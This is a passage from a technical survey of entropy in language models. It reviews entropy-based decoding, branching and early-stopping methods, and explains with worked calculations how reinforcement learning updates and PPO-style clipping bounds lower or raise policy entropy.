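Lowering the temperature reduces the drift, but it also makes the model worse at predicting human text. Entropy-aligned decoding tries to avoid this trade-off by looking ahead. For each candidate token $y$, it estimates $H_{\text{next}}(y)$, the entropy of the next few tokens if the model chose $y$, and changes the candidate's probability accordingly:

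$$q_\alpha(y) \propto q(y)\, e^{-\alpha H_{\text{next}}(y)}$$

Here $q(y)$ is the model's original probability, and $\alpha$ is now the strength of the adjustment. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. The next four tokens have a total entropy of 2 nats after the first token and 6 nats after the second. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the two probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31, so the sampler is more likely to pick the token that leads to more predictable text.

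A negative $\alpha$ favours less predictable text instead. A fixed $\alpha$ pushes in only one direction, although *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* describes the method as steering away from both repetition and gibberish. A positive $\alpha$ makes a token that leads into a predictable loop more likely. Someone also has to choose how many tokens to look ahead and fit $\alpha$ to sample text, so the method is not quite free of settings, although the paper claims it is.

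Looking ahead from every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. The method uses a standard way of sampling, which adds random noise to each token's raw score and picks the token with the highest total. This lets it discard any token that could not win even with the most favourable future entropy. According to the paper's calculation, about four candidates need a full estimate at each position. If each estimate took two sampled continuations of four tokens, the model would make up to 32 extra predictions for every token it wrote, although the method often looks less far ahead.

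In the experiments, GPT-5 judged texts from each method against texts from min-p sampling. On stories, entropy-aligned decoding had a win rate of 58%, compared with 54% for top-k and 51% for top-p. On news summaries, its win rate was 56%, compared with 49% for top-k and 52% for top-p. Its stories also shared fewer phrases with each other than stories from the other competitive samplers did.

On GSM8K, the method reached 85.4%, compared with 79.3% for greedy decoding and 75.6% for the best version of min-p. The paper used a random subset of the problems, and all ten accuracies it reports are multiples of 1/82. If the subset had 82 problems, the lead over greedy decoding was five problems, which could easily be chance. The method also used extra computation that the other samplers didn't get, so five-answer voting, which uses extra computation too, would have been a more informative comparison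 on mathematics.

Looking ahead has some theoretical support. Cao and colleagues proved that a similar adjustment can calibrate a model's entropy without raising its log loss, if another model can predict future entropy accurately. They describe their procedure as impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token. It may also be less useful for assistants, because instruction tuning left the largest models they tested with too little entropy rather than too much.

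### Branching where the model is uncertain

Self-consistency is a simple way to use more computation on a problem. The model writes several complete answers, and the most common final answer is chosen. But every answer starts from the beginning, and much of the computation goes into steps where entropy is low. Entropy-guided search instead splits an answer into several paths at positions where entropy is high.

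Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, set the number of branches at each position with the rule

$$B = \max\left(1, \left\lfloor B_{\max} \cdot \frac{H}{\ln V} \right\rfloor\right)$$

$V$ is the number of possible tokens, $B_{\max}$ is the maximum number of branches, and the brackets mean rounding down. In the three-token example, the entropy is 0.80 nats out of a possible 1.10, or 73%. With $B_{\max} = 5$, this gives 3.65, so the search follows three branches. It scores each path by its total log-probability, adjusted for length, keeps the best five, and returns the highest-scoring path at the end.

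The rule branches much less readily when entropy is calculated over the full vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens, a second branch opens only at about 4.8 nats, the entropy of an even choice among roughly 118 tokens. The method also allows the calculation to cover only the most likely tokens, and with 20 of them, the second branch opens at 1.2 nats.

Evans and colleagues compared their method with voting and with beam search, which follows a fixed number of high-scoring paths. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and university science.

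| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | SciBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.5% | 27.4% | 27.0% | 4.9% |
| Self-consistency, 5 answers | 78.7% | 30.8% | 19.6% | 4.1% |
| Beam search, 3 paths | 81.5% | 29.2% | 28.8% | 6.9% |
| Entropy-informed decoding | 80.5% | 32.8% | 31.3% | 7.4% |

Entropy-informed decoding explored an average of 598 to 1,018 branches per problem, depending on the dataset, while beam search explored 1,200. Voting over five answers of up to 400 tokens each would need up to 2,000 token predictions. Entropy-informed decoding therefore probably used less computation than voting, while matching or slightly exceeding it on mathematics. Its leads there were only about two points, within the margins of error of about two points on GSM8K and four on MATH-500. Its much larger lead on programming is weak evidence about voting in general, because two correct programs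 rarely have identical text, so a vote between them is not very meaningful.

The method may save less time than these counts suggest. Independent answers are easy to generate in parallel, while uneven branching uses the hardware less efficiently, as the paper acknowledges. Because of the 400-token limit, it is also unclear whether the method helps reasoning models that write thousands of tokens.

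The paper supports the rule with a proof that branching by entropy finds more probable text than using a fixed number of branches. But more probable text is not always more accurate, and one of the supporting lemmas appears to be wrong. It implies that at least 50 tokens are plausible when the probability is split evenly among only ten. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theory.

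*Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) branches only where entropy is above its 80th percentile and the most likely next token has a high attention weight on some earlier token. Wei, Zhang and colleagues take a high attention weight as a sign that the next token matters to the meaning, so the second condition is meant to ignore uncertainty about words such as "the". The tree stops branching once it has 20 leaves, and each leaf becomes a complete answer.

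They compared these answers with 20 independent ones, using three Qwen2.5 models and seven datasets. The tree had a higher pass@20 in 15 of the 21 model-dataset combinations, tied in four and was lower in two. The largest gain was on a 2025 mathematics competition, where the smallest model's score rose from 23% to 37%, but that is only four more of the 30 problems. In a separate test with that model on MATH-500, branching at random positions did significantly worse than branching at high-entropy ones, so entropy seemed to help choose where to branch.

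This is only a partial comparison with self-consistency. If one of the 20 answers is right, a user without an answer key still has to pick it out, and the paper doesn't report how often a vote among the tree's answers would do so. The comparison also matched only the number of answers, and the tree may have used fewer tokens than the 20 independent answers because its answers share their opening text.

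### Stopping when the answer has settled

Reasoning models often reach their final answer long before they stop writing. *Settle* (2026) measured this in 500 reasoning traces that Qwen3-4B wrote for MATH-500, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. In 88% of them, the model reached the right answer early and kept it at every later check. Half of these traces reached that answer within the first 21% of their length.

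Stopping at that point would have cut the average trace from 4,151 tokens to 1,704 and raised accuracy from 85.6% to 94.4%. A real system can't do this because it has no way to check which answer is right. With twice the token limit, perfect stopping still saved 57% of the tokens, but accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. Much of the accuracy gain under the lower limit therefore probably came from traces that would otherwise have run out of tokens.

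Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, use entropy to decide when to stop. After each paragraph of reasoning, their program temporarily adds the marker that ends the reasoning and the words "Final answer:". It then measures the entropy $E$ of the next token. This costs about as much as generating one token. The program keeps a running mean $M$ and variance $V$ of these measurements:

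$$M \leftarrow 0.8M + 0.2E, \qquad V \leftarrow 0.8V + 0.2(E - M)^2$$

The model stops reasoning when $V$ falls below a threshold. Older measurements lose about half their weight every three paragraphs, so a single steady reading is not enough to stop it. On MATH-500 and the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the rule reduced token use by 12–22% without lowering accuracy. A small model can also do the monitoring if it has access to the larger model's reasoning. In the experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped Llama-70B and a 4-billion-parameter model stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

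The rule detects when the entropy has become steady, not whether the answer is right, so a model that has settled on a wrong answer may also stop early. On many hard science questions that the model couldn't solve, its entropy kept changing and it used all the available tokens. The main results for that benchmark include only questions that the model eventually answered reliably, so they overstate how much the rule would save on the full set.

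*Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports larger savings of 25–50% with similar accuracy. Its method stops the model's reasoning when an entropy score passes a threshold, which is set for each model using a few example problems. The entropy signal appeared in reasoning models but not in Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so the method may depend on how a model was trained.

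Other stopping rules do not need entropy. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) trained probes on a model's hidden states to determine when to stop. With Qwen3-4B, this cut 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two points. On numerical problems, cutting 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about four points. A program can also check whether the answer has stopped changing. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) found that this saved tokens without harming accuracy on school mathematics and factual questions. Stopping early sometimes improved accuracy, because the models had been revising answers that were already correct.

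*interwhen* (2026) proposed such a rule, which stops after the same answer appears several times in a row, and compared it with the entropy rule of Wang, McInerney and colleagues and with DEER, which uses the model's confidence in a trial answer. It tuned all three on five benchmarks and three models. The repeated-answer rule saved tokens in every combination without lowering accuracy. With Qwen3-30B, it saved 32% on maze problems and 55% on a program-specification task, but savings were as low as 2.4% elsewhere. The other two rules were less reliable and sometimes lowered accuracy. The comparison used whichever setting saved the most tokens without losing accuracy, so a user who has to choose a setting in advance may save less.

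## Why does reinforcement learning lower policy entropy?

Reinforcement learning usually lowers policy entropy because the tokens to which a model already assigns high probability tend to lead to right answers. Training raises their probability further, which leaves less for other tokens. Some updates raise entropy, such as those that reward an unusual but successful step, but in most runs their effect is smaller.

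### How fast entropy falls

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest record of the fall in entropy. The researchers trained 11 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, on mathematics and programming problems. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used GRPO and three other algorithms (RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME) that calculate advantages differently. They left out the bonus for high entropy and the penalty for drifting away from the original model, two common terms that can keep entropy up.

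In every run, policy entropy dropped steeply at first and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of each run's 2,400 parameter updates. By update 800, a third of the way through, the figures were 94% and 93%.

The shared timing doesn't prove that the entropy loss caused the gain. A model that quickly learns which of its existing behaviors succeed would produce both curves. Cui and colleagues also caution that the pattern may not be universal, because other researchers saw different entropy curves with other models or with training text that the model had not written.

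Two papers from October 2026 report this fall in entropy with very different outcomes. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K using GRPO. The model's token entropy fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 in 120 steps and stayed near that level for the remaining 80. Accuracy, averaged over two runs, rose from about 22% to 49% and was still improving after entropy levelled off, so the paper doesn't count this as a collapse.

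*SWE-Ladder* (2026) describes a GRPO run that trained a model to fix software bugs. Average entropy fell from 0.0300 in the first ten iterations to 0.0061 in iterations 61 to 70. Average training reward also fell, from 0.236 to 0.055, while the model wrote twice as many tokens. This is a single run, but it shows that entropy can fall without any gain in performance. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes another failure, in which a search agent's entropy collapsed at step 30.

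### How one update changes entropy

The mathematics starts with a single position. Suppose an update changes the raw score of each token $j$ by a small amount $\Delta z_j$. Probabilities have to sum to one, so a token gains probability only if its score rises by more than the average:

$$\Delta p_j \approx p_j\left(\Delta z_j - \sum_k p_k\,\Delta z_k\right)$$

The change in entropy is approximately $-\sum_j \Delta p_j \ln p_j$. (Differentiating the entropy formula also gives a second term, $-\sum_j \Delta p_j$, but this is zero because the gains and losses in probability cancel.) Substituting the first expression into the second gives

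$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_j p_j\left(\Delta z_j - \sum_k p_k\,\Delta z_k\right)\ln p_j = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p,\ \Delta z)$$

The covariance weights each token by its probability. It is positive when the scores of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones, in which case entropy falls. If every score rises by the same amount, the covariance is zero and entropy does not change.

Suppose a position has only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.500 nats. If an update raises the common token's score by 0.1, the covariance is

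$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times (\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.2) \times 0.1 \approx 0.022$$

The formula therefore predicts a change of −0.022 nats. Recalculating the softmax gives probabilities of 0.816 and 0.184 and an entropy of 0.478, which matches the prediction. If the rare token's score rises by 0.1 instead, the probabilities become 0.784 and 0.216, and entropy rises by 0.022. The approximation is also fairly accurate for larger changes. Raising the common token's score by 1 lowers entropy by 0.211, compared with a prediction of 0.222.

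With more than two tokens, it is less obvious which ones count as common. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a threshold for an update that changes one token's score. Raising the score lowers entropy if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the token entropy at that position, and raises entropy if it is below. A token is therefore common if its surprisal is less than $H$. The threshold is 0.61 in the two-token example. At a position with an entropy of 3 nats it is 0.05, so a token with a probability of 0.1 counts as common.

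### From rewards to scores

The covariance formula holds whatever caused the scores to change. To explain why training lowers entropy, Cui and colleagues add a second step that links the scores to the rewards. Under the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, the expected change in a token's score is

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\, p_j A_j$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $A_j$ is the average advantage of the rollouts that choose token $j$ at this position. Combining the two steps gives

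$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p,\ pA)$$

Suppose rollouts that choose the common token have an average advantage of +0.5, and those that choose the rare one have −2. The advantages average to zero because the model picks the common token four times as often. The common token's score rises by 0.4η and the rare token's falls by 0.4η, so entropy falls by about 0.18η. If the rare token were the better choice, with an advantage of +2 against −0.5, entropy would rise by the same amount. The direction of the change depends on whether the model's most likely token also does better than the alternatives.

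This second step makes the strong simplifying assumption that training can adjust the scores at each position separately. In a real network, all positions share the same parameters, so an update that raises a word's score in one sentence also shifts scores in many other sentences.

### The four cases

Hao and colleagues sort updates into four cases, by whether the token is common or rare and whether its rollout gets a positive or negative advantage. The table shows how much entropy changes in the two-token example when the update moves the token's score by 0.1.

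| Token | Rewarded | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Common (probability 0.8) | −0.022 nats | +0.022 nats |
| Rare (probability 0.2) | +0.022 nats | −0.022 nats |

Rewarding a common token or penalising a rare one lowers entropy because it concentrates probability on tokens that are already likely. Rewarding a rare token or penalising a common one spreads probability more evenly, which raises entropy.

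To test this account, Hao and colleagues altered the updates for 10% of the tokens in one case at a time. They either doubled the weight of updates that should raise entropy or removed updates that should lower it. Each of the four changes left policy entropy higher than in standard GRPO.

### Why the entropy-lowering updates usually win

Hao and colleagues point out that a model samples common tokens more often, so most updates are to common tokens. Rewards for right answers then mostly strengthen those tokens. This explanation is incomplete because the size of each update also matters.

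When the model picks a token with probability $p$, the gradient raises that token's score in proportion to $1 - p$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that other token's probability. With an advantage of 1 and a learning rate of 1, picking the common token in the example widens the gap between the two scores by 0.4, while picking the rare token narrows it by 1.6. The model picks the common token four times as often, but each pick has a quarter of the effect. If both tokens earned the same reward, the effects would cancel on average and entropy would stay about the same.

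Entropy therefore falls on average only if the common token also earns more reward than the rare one. This is plausible for a pretrained model, whose preferences already reflect a lot of correct text. Cui and colleagues found supporting evidence in Qwen2.5-7B, where the covariance started high and declined during training but stayed positive throughout. It was also higher on problems the model usually solved than on hard ones, where its preferences are a poorer guide to what works.

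The surplus of entropy-lowering updates can be small. Cui and colleagues calculated a covariance value for every token in a batch at the first training step, and the average was only 0.003. The highest half of the tokens averaged 0.152, so the other half must have averaged about −0.146, nearly cancelling them out. The formula compares tokens from different positions, so these values are only a rough guide.

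A few tokens had much larger values than the rest, with the top 0.02% averaging 5.65 in the same batch. Yu and colleagues found that such extreme values matter most in wrong answers. After GRPO training, the 1% of tokens with the highest values supplied about 10% of the positive covariance in right answers but 83–92% in wrong ones. This is likely because log-probabilities can't rise above zero but have no lower limit. In right answers, positive covariance comes from many common tokens with log-probabilities near zero. In wrong answers, it comes from penalties on rare tokens, a few of which have extremely low log-probabilities.

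### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Hao and colleagues tested the roles of reward and penalty in GRPO by removing one at a time. Entropy collapsed quickly when the model trained only on right answers, which are rewarded, and stayed high when it trained only on wrong answers, which are penalized.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) ran the same comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had an entropy of about 0.37 nats before training. The table also shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

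| Rollouts used for updates | Policy entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.015 nats | 42.3% |
| Right and wrong answers | 0.018 nats | 45.0% |
| Wrong answers only | 0.884 nats | 42.7% |

Training only on wrong answers left entropy at more than twice its original level. Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. They also attribute this to sampling, because common tokens are sampled most often, so rewards mostly make them more likely and penalties mostly make them less likely.

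The experiments clearly show that the balance between right and wrong answers affects entropy, but the averaged theory doesn't predict such a sharp contrast. Suppose the common token in the two-token example leads to a right answer 60% of the time and the rare one 30% of the time. Giving each right answer an advantage of 1 and ignoring the wrong ones widens the gap between the scores by an average of

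$$0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 1.6 = 0.096$$

Giving each wrong answer an advantage of −1 and ignoring the right ones changes the gap by

$$-0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.7 \times 1.6 = 0.096$$

Both kinds of training should therefore lower entropy by the same amount on average. Training penalizes the common token more often, but it penalizes the rare token more heavily, and the rare token is more likely to be wrong when sampled. In practice, training on wrong answers raises entropy, so the cause must be something the average leaves out. Clipping and repeated updates on the same rollouts are plausible causes, because both can upset the balance between frequent small updates and rare large ones.

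### How well does covariance predict real training?

Researchers have reported results ranging from a near-perfect match between covariance and the actual change in entropy to almost no relationship, mostly because they calculated different things. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that ranking the cases by either quantity gives the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

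| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Covariance over whole responses with the fall in entropy at each training step | Curves of similar shape |
| Hao and colleagues | Covariance estimate with the change in entropy at single tokens | Rank correlation of 0.04–0.08 |
| Hao and colleagues | Their own estimate with the same changes | Rank correlation of 0.61–0.72 |
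| Yu and colleagues | Covariance with measured score changes, between saved versions of a model | Rank correlation of 0.986 |

Cui and colleagues treated each complete response as a single choice. For every prompt, they calculated the covariance over the group of sampled responses, using log-probabilities divided by length, and then averaged over the batch. They used one update per batch, so the rollouts always came from the current model. Their evidence is too weak to support the abstract's claim of an exact match with the entropy changes. The covariance and entropy-change curves both start high and then level off, and two such curves can look alike even if their step-to-step movements are unrelated.

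The comparison also mixes two kinds of entropy. The theory predicts the change in sequence entropy when applied to whole responses, but Cui and colleagues track policy entropy as an average over tokens.

The optimizer may also cause a mismatch. The derivation assumes that each step follows the gradient directly, but optimizers commonly used to train language models, such as Adam, rescale each parameter's step based on its past gradients. The scores may then not change in proportion to the advantages, even if the covariance formula is right.

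Hao and colleagues set a harder test by predicting the change in entropy at individual tokens. The covariance estimate they tested comes from a formula that Cui and colleagues use to pick out influential tokens:

$$\left(\ln p_i - \overline{\ln p}\right)\left(A_i - \overline{A}\right)$$

The bars are averages over all the tokens in a batch. Hao and colleagues object that this treats entropy as uniform across the batch. The theory requires comparing each token with other tokens at the same position, where the average log-probability is $-H$.

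Using the batch average instead of the average at each position can reverse the predicted change in entropy. Suppose the batch has an average log-probability of −0.3 and an average advantage of zero. A token with a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 1 has a log-probability of −0.69, so the batch formula gives −0.39 and predicts that entropy will rise. But if the entropy at that position is 2 nats, the dividing line is a probability of about 0.14. The token is above that line, so rewarding it lowers entropy.

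The estimate that Hao and colleagues propose uses the entropy at the token's own position. Apart from factors for the learning rate, clipping and changes to the model since it wrote the rollout, it multiplies the advantage by

$$-p(1-p)(\ln p + H)$$

This expression is negative for common tokens and positive for rare ones, with the same dividing line at $e^{-H}$. It follows from the covariance formula when the update changes only the chosen token's score, so it can be understood as a more careful application of the same theory. The rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72 came from three Qwen models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. Ordinary correlations, which also reflect the size of the changes, were about 0.4. Shared parameters probably account for some of the remaining error, since the estimate ignores how one token's update affects other positions.

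Yu and colleagues saved versions of each model during training and measured how every token's raw score changed from one version to the next, which avoided relying on the link between rewards and scores. They then calculated the covariance over the full vocabulary. Across 11 runs covering six algorithms and two sizes of Qwen2.5, the covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 comparisons, with a median error of 12.7%.

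This strongly supports the first step of the theory, in which the change in scores determines the change in entropy. Because the calculation uses scores from the model after training, it doesn't test the second step, from advantages to scores, and it can't forecast an update's effect on entropy in advance. Averages over many tokens are also easier to predict than individual changes, because random errors partly cancel.

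The results are therefore mostly compatible. The covariance formula accurately describes how changes in scores affect entropy. Predicting those changes from rewards works moderately well for single tokens if the estimate uses each position's own entropy, and very poorly if it uses batch averages. A direct comparison would calculate all these estimates on the same training run, before and after each update.

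### Repeated updates and less varied data

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so training systems often split each batch of rollouts into smaller parts and update the model after each one. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, so researchers call the later updates off-policy.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one, two or four updates per batch. The last two columns are averages over the five mathematics benchmarks.

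| Updates per batch | Policy entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 nats | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.023 nats | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.018 nats | 45.0% | 71.3% |

Extra updates made entropy fall faster and increased the reward on the training problems. Benchmark accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, while pass@64 fell by about three. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that too many off-policy updates may lead to overfitting.

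Entropy can fall without off-policy updates. With a single update per batch, it still dropped from about 0.37 to 0.12 nats. When Jin and colleagues loosened the upper clipping bound so that entropy rose during training, more updates per batch made it rise faster, so extra updates seem to amplify whatever trend is already present. The experiment can't separate the effect of outdated rollouts from the effect of more training, because using four updates per batch also quadruples the number of updates for the same number of rollouts.

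The training problems also affect entropy. Jin and colleagues drew subsets from a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, either at random or with a clustering algorithm that selected less varied problems. Entropy ended lower with smaller subsets. At the same size, it was also lower with the clustered subsets than with the random ones, except at 5,031 problems. Less variety therefore appears to make entropy fall faster, perhaps because the model repeatedly sees similar problems and becomes certain about how to solve them.

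The low entropy did not necessarily make the model less accurate. With only 616 clustered problems, it performed about as well as with the full set.

Hao and colleagues found that the entropy curve also depended on which of three mathematics datasets was used, and that entropy started at different levels and fell at different speeds in different models. Entropy fell beyond the training problems too, following very similar curves on four mathematics test sets. Jin and colleagues measured entropy on the text of the prompts and found that it also fell for unrelated subjects, though less than for mathematics.

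## How does the clipping rule in training change entropy?

At its standard settings, clipping tends to lower policy entropy because it cancels many rewards for rare tokens that would have raised entropy. Clipping also cancels some penalties on rare tokens, which raises entropy, so changing its two limits can either raise or lower entropy.

Entropy can fall without any clipping, as it did in Jin and colleagues' run with a single update per batch. The clipping rule has no effect until a first update on a batch has changed the model, so it played no part in that run.

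### The clipped objective

GRPO took the rule from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Its purpose is to keep the model close to the version that wrote the rollouts. For each token in a rollout, the training program compares the token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it:

$$\rho = \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

The token then adds this amount to the total that training tries to maximise:

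$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

$A$ is the advantage, and $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ are the lower and upper allowances, both usually 0.2. With these values, the clip function raises any ratio below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers any ratio above 1.2 to 1.2.

Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 and its ratio has reached 1.3. The formula gives the smaller of 1.3 and 1.2, which is 1.2. A slightly higher ratio would still give 1.2, so the token has no influence on the next update. The same happens to a token with an advantage of −1 once its ratio drops below 0.8. But if a token with an advantage of 1 has a ratio of 0.7, the formula gives 0.7, and training can still raise the token's probability.

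One large update can carry a token's probability past a clipping bound, and updates to other tokens can move it further because they change the same parameters.

### Why the upper bound mostly affects rare tokens

The bounds apply to ratios, so a rare token can gain very little probability before it reaches the upper bound. The table shows how much a rewarded token's probability can rise with an upper allowance of 0.2, and how much its raw score must increase to reach that limit if the other scores stay the same.

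| Probability in the rollout | Probability at the upper bound | Score increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.18 |
| 60% | 72% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 108%, so never reached | – |

No token that starts above 83% can reach the bound. Rare tokens also get there sooner because each reward raises their scores by more.

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events in the first ten steps of a GRPO run and found that most involved low-probability tokens. Rewarding a rare token raises entropy, so when clipping cancels that reward, it removes one of the things that keep entropy up.

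### Clip-Higher

*DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems. With standard GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the rollouts for some prompts became nearly identical. The paper's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper clipping parameter from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2.

A token with a probability of 1% can then rise to 1.28% instead of 1.2%. The difference compounds over batches because the ratio in each new batch is relative to the token's latest probability. If every batch raised the token exactly to the bound, its probability would pass 50% after 16 batches instead of 22. In the experiment, Clip-Higher kept entropy higher and made the rollouts more varied.

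The researchers did not increase the lower allowance because they expected an increase to push the probabilities of some tokens to zero, leaving the model fewer responses to sample.

### Clipping events and clipping bounds

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses "clip-high" to mean clipping a rewarded token at the upper bound, which lowers entropy. "Clip-Higher" is easy to confuse with this term, but it means raising the upper bound, which makes clip-high events less common and so raises entropy. The paper uses "clip-low" to mean clipping a penalised token at the lower bound. Penalising a rare token lowers entropy, so cancelling the penalty by clipping raises it.

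Park and colleagues use "Clip-Lower" to mean a smaller lower allowance, while Jin and colleagues use it to mean a larger one.

| Change | Effect on clipping | Effect on entropy | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger upper allowance | Cancels fewer rewards | Raises it | Clip-Higher (*DAPO*) |
| Smaller upper allowance | Cancels more rewards | Lowers it | – |
| Larger lower allowance | Cancels fewer penalties | Lowers it | Clip-Lower (Jin and colleagues) |
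| Smaller lower allowance | Cancels more penalties | Raises it | Clip-Lower (Park and colleagues), Clip-Tighter (Jin and colleagues) |

### Clipping when rewards are random

In normal training, both the rewards and the clipping affect entropy. To study clipping alone, Park and colleagues considered rewards that have nothing to do with the response. Good and bad advantages are then equally likely for every token, and without clipping their effects on entropy cancel to a first approximation. With clipping, the change in entropy at one position is approximately

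$$\Delta H \approx c\,\Big[P_{\text{low}}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q]-\mathbb{E}[Q \mid \text{low}]\big) - P_{\text{high}}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q]-\mathbb{E}[Q \mid \text{high}]\big)\Big], \qquad Q = p\,(\ln p + H)$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant, and $P_{\text{low}}$ and $P_{\text{high}}$ are the probabilities that a token drawn from the current model falls below the lower bound or above the upper bound, respectively. $Q$ is positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones, with the dividing line again at $e^{-H}$.

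The theorem gives the expected result, that clipping at the bottom raises entropy and clipping at the top lowers it, only if tokens beyond either bound have a lower average $Q$ than tokens in general. Both differences in round brackets are then positive. Park and colleagues note that this condition can fail, but in their estimates it held throughout training for two small Qwen and Llama models.

A later version of the paper proves that the condition is very likely to hold where one token has nearly all the probability. If the top token falls from 95% to 93%, its ratio is 0.98, well inside the bounds. The other tokens together rise from 5% to 7%, an average ratio of 1.4, so only these rare tokens can cross a bound.

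With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the proof applies only where the top token has a probability of at least about 98.7%. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token's probability was at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions but not the uncertain ones, which contribute most of the entropy and for which the evidence comes from experiments. The shape of the distribution clearly matters, because entropy stayed roughly constant when training started from a model with random weights, whose predictions are nearly uniform.

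The main experiments used problems from GSM8K but gave each response a 50% chance of a reward, whether or not it was right. With both allowances at 0.2, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Raising the upper allowance or reducing the lower one increased entropy, and a small enough lower allowance kept it level.

Equal allowances above and below 1 may lead to more clipping at the upper bound, partly because the upper bound is proportionally closer to 1. A probability ratio that falls to 0.8 must rise by 25% to return to 1, whereas the upper bound of 1.2 allows a rise of only 20%. An upper allowance of 0.25 would make the two bounds proportionally equal, and Clip-Higher's 0.28 goes slightly further.

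### Tests with real rewards

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and several pairs of bounds. Before training, its entropy was about 0.37 nats.

| Lower allowance | Upper allowance | Final policy entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 nats |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.539 nats |
| 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.016 nats |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.047 nats |
| No clipping | No clipping | 0.067 nats |

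All the changes go in the expected direction, although the drop from 0.018 to 0.016 is too small to mean much. Compared with the run without clipping, the standard bounds lowered entropy, while Clip-Higher's bounds raised it to eight times that run's level. Clip-Higher therefore does more than weaken clipping, because it still cancels penalties on rare tokens while letting more of their rewards through.

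The later version of Park and colleagues' paper has the clearest test of whether clipping causes entropy to change. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B one update with real rewards, then made four copies of the model and its AdamW optimizer. They gave each copy a second update on the same data, with clipping at neither bound, only the lower, only the upper, or both. Clipping at the lower bound raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and clipping at the upper bound lowered it by 0.0015 to 0.0016 nats. The test covers only a single step, but it shows that these directions hold in a real network with shared parameters.

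Real rewards also lower entropy on their own. When Park and colleagues removed the upper bound and kept the lower allowance at 0.2, entropy rose with coin-flip rewards but fell with real ones. To keep entropy steady with real rewards on GSM8K, they also had to reduce the lower allowance to 0.15. Reducing it too far could make entropy grow out of control.

Removing the upper bound also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, while the accuracy of single answers hardly changed (38.0% and 38.2%). Removing the lower bound instead reduced pass@32 to 50.2% and single-answer accuracy to 35.6%. These are averages over three runs that varied by several points, so the gain in pass@32 is more convincing than the smaller differences.

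Fixed clipping bounds are the same for rare and common tokens. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) proposes bounds that tighten as a token's probability rises. Loosening the upper bound for rare tokens lets rewards raise their probabilities further, which should increase entropy, while loosening the lower bound lets penalties reduce them further, which should decrease it. Adjusting the two bounds separately would let a trainer raise or lower entropy during a run.

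### Random rewards without clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (ICLR 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems with coin-flip rewards. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

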